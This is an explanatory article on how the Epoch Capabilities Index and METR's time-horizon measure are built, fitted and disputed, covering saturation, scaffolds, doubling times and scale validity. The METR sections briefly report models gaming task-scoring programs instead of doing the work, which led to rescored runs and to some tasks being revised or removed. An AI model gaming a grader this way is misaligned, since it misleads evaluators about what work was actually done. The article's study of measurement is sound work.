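The index is fitted without training compute or release dates, which is its most useful property for studying the relationship between capability and compute. Epoch AI's benchmark-based compute estimates assume that relationship, but the index doesn't. If its values form a straight line against log compute, that line isn't a result of assumptions about compute in the fit.

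The method also works when some scores are missing. A new model needs only a handful of results, and a new benchmark can be added once enough existing models have been tested on it. The method needs little new data because most of the scores already exist, whereas leaderboards that rank models by human preference need a steady supply of votes.

Epoch AI leaves out models released before 2023 because it has too few scores for them, so the public index doesn't cover the years from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues extended their fit back to 2019, but that added only about 100 scores, and they consider the results for those years much less reliable.

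### Benchmarks at the edge of the range

When a benchmark is new and hard, nearly every score on it is close to zero, and a wide range of difficulties fits such scores about equally well. Suppose the best model so far scores 2%, which has a logit of −3.9. The benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's capability if its slope is 1, but only 1.9 units above if its slope is 2. These estimates differ by 2 units, which is more than three years of progress at the original rate. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

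If a benchmark's difficulty is overestimated, the capability of a model that does well on it can be overestimated too, until results from more models correct both estimates. Epoch AI refits everything whenever new results arrive and warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores haven't changed, so a published value needs a date.

Saturation causes the opposite problem. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, uses a simplified model to estimate how precisely a single FrontierMath Tier 4 score determines an AI model's index value. A score of 50% gives a value of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4. The post warns that its curves are rough, but any S-curve loses precision near the top. Astra already scores near the top of Tier 4, so precise index values for the strongest models now depend on a supply of harder benchmarks.

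Epoch AI gives a model an ECI value only if the model has at least four corrected scores between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models that Epoch AI could place only by very low or very high scores, where the benchmark curves are flat. The four scores may still come from benchmarks that measure different things.

### Which benchmarks count, and how often

Classic item response theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead, because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. As a result, the weight of a set of questions depends on how its designers divided it into benchmarks. MMLU, an exam with about 16,000 questions, enters the fit as one score per model. If someone split it at random into two exams of 8,000 questions each, it would count twice, even with the same answers from every model.

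The current fit counts some related tests separately, though nobody has split a benchmark just to give it more weight. FrontierMath contributes one score for Tiers 1–3 and another for Tier 4. ARC-AGI and OSWorld, a test of computer use, each appear in an older and a newer version. These versions differ in difficulty, so keeping both adds information. But a model that is unusually good at abstract puzzles benefits twice from ARC-AGI, and the fit treats the two results as independent evidence. This makes the Bayesian intervals too narrow, because two related scores provide less information about a model's general capability than two unrelated ones.

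The mix of subjects is also a choice. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general cover only part of economically useful work. The growth rate stayed stable when they dropped benchmarks at random, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on any individual test, but this check can't detect a bias that all the tests share.

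### Scores from unequal conditions

A model's score depends on the prompt, how long the model may think, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it through a task. Epoch AI keeps these conditions consistent in its own evaluations, but external evaluations often use different scaffolds for different models, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from their scaffolds.

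Epoch AI uses a model's best score on each benchmark across all the settings tried, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This is fair to models that need a particular setting to do well, but it also favours models that people have tested in more ways, since the best of several noisy results is likely to be a lucky one. The index also doesn't adjust for the computation a model spends on answering. Longer reasoning can raise a model's score without changing its training compute, so on a plot against training compute the gain looks like better software.

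Developers can also choose which results to publish, or tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities twice, once from recent benchmarks that a leading developer had reported and once from recent benchmarks that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year of frontier progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so this was weak evidence of gaming. The comparison pooled all developers, so it could not show whether some tuned their models more than others. Epoch AI cites some evidence that models with downloadable weights are more heavily tuned to benchmarks than closed models. If so, the index makes the downloadable models look closer to the frontier than they are.

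### One number for many skills

The equation gives each model a single capability score, so it can't represent a model that is ahead in coding and behind in vision. Ho and colleagues found such models when they examined the errors in their fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

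Greg Burnham studied this pattern in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. He applied principal component analysis, the technique Ruan and colleagues used, to almost the same data. Two components explained most of the variation in scores. The larger roughly matched what the index measures. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

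The index is still useful despite that component, because one number predicts most scores fairly well. But the component does affect comparisons between developers. If a company moves its effort from mathematics to coding, its next model's score may rise faster or slower depending on which tests the index includes, even if the company trains no more efficiently than before.

As a partial remedy, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model with a general score of 160. Highly specialised models can still get a low general score despite being very good in their own field.

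*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives every model four ability scores instead of one and includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. It adds axes because a single scale cannot rank people and models correctly on both abstract puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people do nearly perfectly on the puzzles but little better than chance on the science questions, while many models do the reverse.

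In outline, the expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × logistic(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, the θs are the test-taker's four abilities, and the ws are weights that show how much the benchmark depends on each ability. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once never settled on a solution.

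The fit produced the four abilities, and the Lab named them after the benchmarks that depended on them most. They are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model does on its own) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The four-ability version predicted scores held back from the fit much better than a single axis did.

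A single number doesn't show how much the comparison between models and humans varies by capability. As of late August 2026, the best models were above every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning, with probabilities of 85% to 95%. On agentic capabilities, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. Humans were also ahead on legacy QA, but that result means little because nobody had run those tests on recent frontier models.

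Fitting more axes requires more data, but the Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities, so the Lab added two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as generalists, and committees at least as good as their members, on every ability. The second was that each new release in a model line is probably better than the one before, by a larger margin if more time has passed. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the frontier was still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

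The four-axis version also loses an advantage of the original index because of its assumption about releases. This version uses release dates, so a steady rise over time is partly an input. Someone who wants to separate the effects of compute and software from the passage of time is better off with the single axis, despite what it leaves out, or with one of Epoch AI's single-field indices.

### Anthropic's internal version

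According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, to track how fast its models' capabilities were growing. Anthropic's version uses the equation from Ho and colleagues, but combines data from external and internal benchmarks.

Values from Anthropic's version of the index can't be compared with Epoch AI's, so a growth rate from Anthropic's version can't be combined with a compute slope from Epoch AI's. A model's position depends on the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks in the fit, and using different benchmarks changes the distances between models as well as their absolute values. Setting the same two models to 130 and 150 wouldn't solve this. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did so in its own single-axis version, and its values still differed from Epoch AI's because it used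 other benchmarks, entered each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker and included humans. Outsiders can examine the Lab's list of benchmarks, but they can't repeat Anthropic's fit because it depends on internal tests.

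## How METR's time horizon is built

METR's time horizon is measured in the time a human expert needs for a task, a unit that comes from outside AI testing, unlike that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, defines the horizon as the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts that an AI agent (a model together with its scaffold) will succeed with a given reliability. METR reports horizons for 50% and 80% reliability.

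### Tasks, people and runs

Time Horizon 1.1, the best-documented task set, has 228 tasks that take humans from about one second to more than 20 hours. Of these, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, 66 short ones come from SWAA, and five optimisation problems from AI research come from RE-Bench. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program checks the result. Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault counts as a long task.

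To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as quickly as they can. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid human time, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

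METR then tries each model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. After that, each agent attempts every task in the main set, usually six to eight times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. METR then has a success rate and a human time for each task.

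### Reading a fitted curve

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry sets out the curve that METR fits to each model's results:

p(t) = logistic(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes humans time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p(t) is 50%. METR fits the curve by finding the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Tasks within a family resemble each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

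Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which comes close to METR's fit for that model, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is

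h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 12 hours × 0.099 ≈ 1 hour 11 minutes

which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would go with an 80% horizon of three hours. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because the suite contains no task longer than 30 hours.

Two parameters describe the whole curve, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on hard tasks, those it completes about 20% of the time, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

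METR's equation is almost the same as the one behind the index, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. The index estimates difficulties from AI scores, whereas METR fixes them in advance from human times. METR can therefore fit each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older values, as it can in the index. METR's equation has a slope for each model, while the index has one for each benchmark.

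### What the number doesn't mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 12-hour task. METR originally estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves much of its difficulty for a model unexplained.

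A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. METR's testers don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project well may be much faster. METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored that way.

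### Two suites and their doubling times

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon in March 2025. By then, the frontier horizon, the longest of any model so far, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR applied the method to new models through 2025 but had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could easily game them. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose to 31. METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the other 26.

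The doubling time depends on the task suite and even more on the first year in the fit. The ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals.

| Models in the fit | March 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The three figures for Time Horizon 1.1 are equivalent to growth of about 3.6x, 6.9x and 17x per year. Two analysts with the same data can therefore get annual growth rates that differ almost fivefold if one starts in 2019 and the other in 2024. The growth figure since 2019 also relies on old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest.

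Measured growth was faster on the new suite because it lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which changes the quantity it estimates. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models in the first version, leaving out several that had been far from the frontier at release. These omissions hardly affect a plot of the frontier, but anyone fitting horizons against compute needs weaker models too.

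METR also moved its runs from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Both differences are well within the confidence intervals. But when METR compared scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on Vivaria, so their horizons depended somewhat on the scaffold.

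Within weeks, the larger suite was nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take humans more than eight hours. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and few were left. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current tasks.

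### The November 2026 update

METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. According to the rest of the title, these skills "are getting harder to measure". The paper also uses a measure called MCI, whose modelling method is separate from the time horizon diagnostics.

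*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is longer than Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

Faisal also cites a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This falls between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so by itself it isn't evidence of a speed-up or a slowdown. Some coverage of the update puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months, but the figure in the March 2025 announcement was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

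The update also includes open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them from a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A week-long horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence of how well models would choose research directions over a week.

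### What an outside unit offers

Someone who has never seen METR's tasks can understand that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of about 12 hours, but would learn little from two index values. Nguyen and Fithian call this link to an external scale the key idea of METR's plot, and say the index gives up such a link to combine many benchmarks.

Time also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon 180 times as long as another. But equal ratios may not represent equal progress, since Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes.

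METR uses the same task format whether a person would need seconds or a day to do the task. An agent gets instructions, works in a computer environment and submits something that a program can score. This let METR place GPT-2 and the models of 2026 on one chart, while the public index leaves out models from before 2023. But METR had to adapt the scaffold heavily for the oldest models, which is one reason it didn't retest them in 2026.

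Long tasks also test whether a model can keep a long series of steps on track, which many question-and-answer benchmarks don't. When METR introduced the measure, it observed that agents struggled more with carrying out long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. Making fewer mistakes, or noticing and recovering from them, helps a model a lot on a task with hundreds of steps but very little on a multiple-choice exam.

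Like the index, the horizon is fitted without release dates or training compute. The roughly exponential growth over time is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the fit.

### Sensitivity to the fit

As the suite saturated, horizons for the strongest models came to depend more on how METR fitted the curve. On March 3, 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that it had mistakenly included in the fit. The penalty had made every curve a little too shallow, so strong models' curves reached 50% at longer tasks, while weak models' horizons tended to come out too short. This made growth look slightly too fast. Removing the penalty reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

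Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. The standard method is sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives failure on a very short task a probability near zero, but models do occasionally fail such tasks. The fit accounts for those failures by flattening the whole curve, and there are too few long tasks to constrain the other end. Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

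Across recent models, reasonable alternative fits lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian found the same advantage on a broader set of tests, so a common slope is probably a better default than METR's separate ones. A common slope puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours. It also makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two grow at the same rate.

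A few tasks can affect a model's horizon as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. When Barry dropped the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench. On one of its problems, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, while Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to do particularly well on optimisation problems, and Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

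METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks. METR calculates them by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time and measuring the spread of the results. The intervals often extend by a factor of about two in either direction. Barry considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any decision about the curve.

### Errors in the human times

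The intervals leave out errors in the task lengths. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated.

Barry estimated the size of the effect by adding noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. On private tasks alone it gave 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the bottom of the interval that Cotra reports. Barry warns against relying on these figures, because the method extends a trend into a range without data. A cruder check, which capped every task length at eight hours,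 lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. The noise correction barely changed 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. If the correction is right, the newest models' horizons were overestimated, which made growth look faster than it was.

The trend held up better in a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), where doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and doubling times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts, which METR's averages ignore, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who fail would have needed longer than those who succeed.

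Errors in the human times affect doubling times less than they affect the horizons themselves, because doubling times depend on ratios between horizons. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, correcting the error adds the same amount to each ln t, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one that the available data can't rule out, which is that METR's human testers may have been stronger on the harder tasks. There are about 7.5 doublings from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest, correcting for this would give 8.5 doublings in the same period and a doubling time about 12% shorter.

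Barry's correction for noise lowers the top horizons, and ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts raises them, so it is uncertain whether they are too high or too low overall.

### Disputes over the threshold

Critics disagree much more about the level of the 80% horizon. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. It argues that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and that hard ones lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it.

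In Barry's results, by contrast, most of the alternatives raised the 80% horizon. Some of them follow the success rates at each task length without assuming a particular shape, and for Opus 4.6 the estimates from all the methods differed by a factor of only about two. A tenfold error in the average success rate at a given length should have been visible there. According to the post, the correction should change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it shifts the level of the horizons and not their growth.

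*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* drops the fixed threshold altogether. It asks up to what task length a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail at long tasks. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If the log-odds of success are α − β ln t for both the model and the humans, the two curves cross where

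ln t = (α_model − α_human) / (β_model − β_human)

When the two slopes are similar, the denominator is small, so a modest improvement in the model moves the crossing a long way. Some of the faster growth may therefore come from the definition. If the slopes are equal, the curves never cross. Comparing models with people of limited reliability is sensible, but the result is too unstable to use as a capability scale when fitting against compute.

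### Other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons in other domains, where it found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A critic of the original plot replied in a comment at Transformer that the agreement between domains is weaker evidence than it appears. Many of the human times in the other domains are annotators' guesses, and AI companies tune their models heavily for all of these benchmarks, so the same errors could affect every trend. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Kwa and Cheng (2025) and Mertens and colleagues (2026), who question the validity of time horizons outside software.

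Models can do much better on some tasks than on others of the same length, even within software. In METR's original research, agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Growth rates may also differ. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding success. Progress on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, didn't show the same acceleration, but the benchmark had only a year of data from before reasoning models, which was too little to rule it out.

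The largest reported gap is between horizons on benchmark tasks and horizons on work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported from internal use with METR horizons estimated from the same models' index scores. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the frontier on September 1, 2026, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 177 times the one of about 9 minutes for Google.

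The exact ratios deserve little weight because they rest on horizons converted from the index rather than measured, and because 80% is an awkward threshold for everyday work. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible as posed, no model can reach 80%. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would leave doubling times unchanged, but Naam reports that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period for such a noisy quantity, but if the difference persists, a fit of METR's horizons against compute will overstate how much extra compute lengthens the real tasks that models can complete.

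## Whether equal steps on each scale mean equal progress

If capability rises in a straight line against log compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. It adds the same amount of progress only if a point represents equal progress everywhere on the scale. If a point near the top represented twice as much progress as a point near the bottom, a tenfold increase in compute would add twice as much progress near the top, even though the line was straight.

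### Order and intervals

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how freely their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Stevens's example is mineral hardness, where the numbers rank the minerals but don't show how much harder one is than the next. Squaring every number would lose nothing, because the ranking would stay the same. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts everywhere, so only the zero and the unit can be changed without losing information. In Celsius, for example, which is an interval scale, the steps from 10 to 20 degrees and from 20 to 30 degrees are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, where each is 18 degrees.

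The same numbers can be an exact measure of one thing and a poor measure of another. Ballou (2008), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, gives the example of the number of correct answers on a school test. It is an exact count, but if the questions differ in difficulty, it isn't an interval scale of what students have learned. Time horizons raise the same problem. An hour is always an hour of human time, but an extra hour of horizon may not always reflect the same gain in AI capability. METR's figures for three models give opposite answers about which of two gains was larger, depending on whether one counts hours or doublings:

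| Gain | In hours | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.6 minutes) to GPT-5 (3.6 hours) | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 (3.6 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | 8.4 | 1.7 |

Both columns rank the three models the same way. An increasing transformation, such as taking the logarithm, never changes a ranking, but it can change whether a trend looks straight. Any smooth, steadily rising curve becomes a straight line under some increasing transformation, so finding a scale on which one trend looks straight doesn't show that the scale is right. The evidence would be stronger if a single scale straightened many trends, such as the plots against compute for model families of very different capability.

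### One fit, two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, which takes the difficulty of each test into account. Ballou found specialists in educational testing divided over whether this method produces interval scales, on which equal steps mean equal differences in ability. Some say it does, while others call the scales ordinal or arbitrary. One of the main objections, which Ballou illustrates with work by Lord from 1975, is that an analyst can apply any increasing transformation to the abilities and undo it inside the formula for the scores. The new scale then fits the data exactly as well as the old one.

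This is easy to do with the index. Its predicted score is logistic(a × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the benchmark's slope. If C* = exp(C) and D* = exp(D), the same prediction becomes

score = C*^a / (C*^a + D*^a)

C and C* predict the same scores, so no benchmark result can be evidence for one over the other. But the capability frontier that Ho and colleagues found rises in a straight line on C, by 0.55 units a year, and grows exponentially on C*, by 73% a year.

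The decision to write every benchmark's curve as a logistic function of C − D fixes the intervals of the index. Equal steps in the index therefore mean equal changes in the log-odds of success on any given benchmark, and the only changes to the scale that preserve this are moving its zero or changing its unit. Epoch AI similarly describes the index as linear. It says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about need not be linear in the index.

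The data only modestly support the logistic rule, because Ho and colleagues' alternative, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted about equally well. The two curves imply different intervals between models. If three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark, the logistic curve spaces them about equally, while the straight line makes the first gap almost four times the second. Because the index combines many benchmarks, a model near the ceiling of one is usually in the middle of another, where the two curves differ less. The choice of curve therefore probably distorts short stretches of the scale more than the long-run trend.

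Ballou adds that even a well-supported interval scale may not measure what its users want to know. Equal changes in log-odds on benchmarks might not be equal changes in usefulness or in the difficulty of making the next improvement.

Research on school tests shows how much a trend can depend on the choice of scale. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) applied order-preserving transformations to reading scores from two surveys of American children. In one survey, plausible transformations turned a growing gap between black and white pupils into a shrinking one. In the other, they greatly reduced the gap's growth. In response, *Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap* (Penney, 2017) proposed a way to normalise scores that gives the same result under any order-preserving transformation. Estimates of software progress can be similarly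 unaffected by these transformations, under one condition.

### What survives a change of scale

Suppose capability depends on training compute F and accumulated efficiency A only through their product, which is effective compute. Any measure of capability that rises with effective compute can then be written as

M = h(ln F + ln A)

where h is some smooth increasing function. It could be a straight line, an S-curve or an exponential. Let g be the yearly growth of ln A, so that the efficiency gain is exp(g).

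The compute slope is how much M rises per unit of ln F when software is held fixed. By the chain rule, this is h′, the steepness of h at the model's level of effective compute. If compute stays fixed and software improves for a year, ln A grows at a rate of g, so M rises at a rate of h′ × g. Dividing the yearly rise by the compute slope gives

(h′ × g) / h′ = g

The steepness cancels, so the answer doesn't depend on h. Suppose that at some level of capability the log of the time horizon rises by 1.5 per unit of ln F and by 1.8 a year at fixed compute, a ratio of 1.2. At a horizon of four hours, the same rates in plain hours are 6 hours per unit of ln F and 7.2 hours a year, again a ratio of 1.2. Log horizons, plain horizons and index values would all give an efficiency gain of exp(1.2), or 3.3x, a year.

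In general, h′ cancels only if both rates come from the same level of capability, because otherwise it can differ between the numerator and the denominator. A straight line removes this problem because h′ is then the same everywhere. To estimate software progress, an analyst can then measure the compute slope on small, old, well-documented models and use it for the newest ones.

Another way to meet the condition is to compare the compute that older and newer models need for the same score. Hernandez and Brown did this when they measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They could have used any increasing function of the ImageNet score without changing their answer.

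### A slope from the wrong level

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ln F grows by 1.4 a year, about 4x more compute, and ln A grows by 1.2, a 3.3x efficiency gain. Effective compute then grows by 2.6 log units a year. An analyst measures a compute slope of one point per log unit on older models, but at the capability frontier the slope is two points per log unit.

The frontier therefore rises by 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 points a year. The analyst expects compute to account for 1.4 of them and credits software with the other 3.8. Dividing 3.8 by the measured slope of 1 gives an annual efficiency gain of exp(3.8), or about 45x.

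Doubling the steepness did more than double the estimate of g, because the analyst also credited software with part of the effect of compute. If r is the steepness at the frontier divided by the steepness where the analyst measured the slope, and c is the yearly growth of ln F, then

estimated g = r × (c + g) − c

With the same growth rates as before, other values of r give these results:

| Steepness at the frontier relative to the measured slope (r) | Estimated efficiency gain per year |
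|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9x |
| 0.8 | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.3x (correct) |
| 1.25 | 6.4x |
| 1.5 | 12x |
| 2 | 45x |

A scale that is a quarter steeper at the frontier nearly doubles the estimate of software progress, while one that is half as steep makes software appear to get worse. The error is larger when compute grows faster.

Ho and colleagues may have made this error, because they took the compute slope from Meta's Llama families and the yearly rise from frontier models. Better algorithms might also change the slope itself, but Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this. If the slope does change, even measuring both rates at the same capability level would give an answer valid only for that level.

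### A flat stretch in METR's scale

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces whose shape the data determine. The only restriction was that difficulty couldn't fall as tasks got longer. In symbols,

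log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the model's ability, t is the human time and f is the spline. All models share the same f and β. In METR's version f is a straight line.

The spline was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's tasks, raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar chances of success at every task length that Nguyen and Fithian compared.

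They also fitted a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, and tasks from the same family can resemble each other. This version accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. In 83% of model-task pairs, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's equation would have predicted about 60% if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide less information than eight independent attempts would, and the fuller version gives them less weight.

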